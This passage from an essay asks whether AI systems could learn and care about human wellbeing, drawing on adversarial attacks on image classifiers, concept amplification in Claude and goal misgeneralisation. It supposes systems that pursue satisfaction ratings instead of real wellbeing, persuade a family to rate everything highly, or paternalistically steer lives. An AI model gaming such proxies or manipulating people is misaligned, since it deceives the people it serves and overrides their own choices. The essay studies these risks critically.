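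The earlier example, in which mood, friendships and sense of purpose each add a tenth of their level to the others every year, shows how large the difference can be. After three years, every pair of goods correlated at 0.71. People whose mood is then three units above average will have friendships that are, on average, about 2.1 units above the mean. But if a drug raises someone's mood by three units once and changes nothing else directly, their friendships will improve by only 0.3 units after one year and about 0.66 after three.

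So the correlation exaggerates how much the drug improves her friendships, even if a better mood does improve them. If an upbeat temperament had caused the correlation instead, the drug might not improve them. Nozick's experience machine is the extreme case, since it would supply any amount of pleasant feeling but no real friends.

Image classifiers, which are programs that label photographs, are a useful comparison. On ordinary photographs, they mostly label apples and toasters as people would. But someone who knows how a classifier works can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. If we instead adjust an image until the program's score for "apple" is as high as possible, the result often doesn't look like an apple to people.

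Other learners might not form the same concept, partly because programs can use different clues from people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that many image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so they tend to label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Ordinary photographs don't reveal this difference because cats nearly always have both a cat's shape and its fur. Satisfaction and pleasant feeling go together less reliably, but a learner that used only one of them could still agree with people about most lives. In Tomas's case, as in the picture of the cat, the clues conflict.

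Changing how a classifier works can bring it closer to human vision. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan trained classifiers on several versions of each image at once, from sharp to very blurred. To make these classifiers mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and turn the white parts into snow, changes that also make the cloud look more like a mountain to people. Jie Zhang and colleagues later showed that attacks designed for this method could still fool the classifiers most of the time, so the improvement was smaller than it first appeared.

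A designer could try something similar with wellbeing by having a system favour only changes that improve satisfaction, feelings, purpose and relatives' ratings together. The drug would look much less attractive, since it improves mood and little else. But this protects only against errors that the measures don't share. For example, a system could raise all four by persuading the whole family to think well of everything.

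A better reply to the objection about boundaries is that people don't agree about them either. *Convergence of abstractions* notes that people share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but argue over whether a particular colour is blue or green. Yet nobody concludes that they lack a shared concept of blue. Hedonists and Aristotelians disagree about Tomas, so a learner that disagreed with one of them about him would be in the same position as the other. On this view the fourth premise is too strong, and it would be enough if a learner's boundaries differed from ours no more than ours differ from one another's.

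That standard is fair for an observer who only describes people's lives, but less reassuring for one who can change them. A hedonist and an Aristotelian who run a hospital together will rarely disagree, because nearly everything they can do for a patient helps on both views. If they could redesign people's lives completely, each might choose a future that the other considered a disaster.

### Recognising wellbeing and caring about it

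None of the four premises implies that a learner who has the concept of wellbeing would want anyone to do well. A confidence trickster has to notice who is lonely and what would comfort them so that he can take their savings, and he may understand his victims' wellbeing more accurately than their own children do. A person can also want others to do well but have a faulty concept of wellbeing, like a loving grandmother who thinks that a fat child is a healthy child.

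*Convergence of abstractions* makes the same distinction for AI systems. Even if a system represents human values accurately enough, its designers still have to build something that "points" to that representation as the thing to pursue. This would be easier if the system used the same concepts as people, because the designers would know what to look for.

Researchers already have crude ways to find a concept inside an AI system and strengthen it. AISafety.info mentions an experiment in which Anthropic located the pattern of activity that its model Claude used for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. Claude then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, but it didn't start trying to protect it. Amplifying a concept of wellbeing might likewise produce a system that constantly talks about wellbeing without trying to protect it.

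Training a system to promote wellbeing raises the earlier problem with correlations. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that even if designers specify the right goal, a system may learn a different one that was correlated with it during training. If every person in the training examples who was doing well also gave high satisfaction ratings, training would reward aiming for high ratings as much as aiming for good lives. The system could then pursue the ratings even if it had an excellent concept of wellbeing.

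A system that did care about wellbeing would also need a way to handle people's disagreements about it. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that such a system could be paternalistic, steering everyone towards one idea of a good life, and they want people and communities to keep control over which idea it uses. Tomas could then ask for help with waking at three, even if the system had concluded from his moods that he should leave the monastery.
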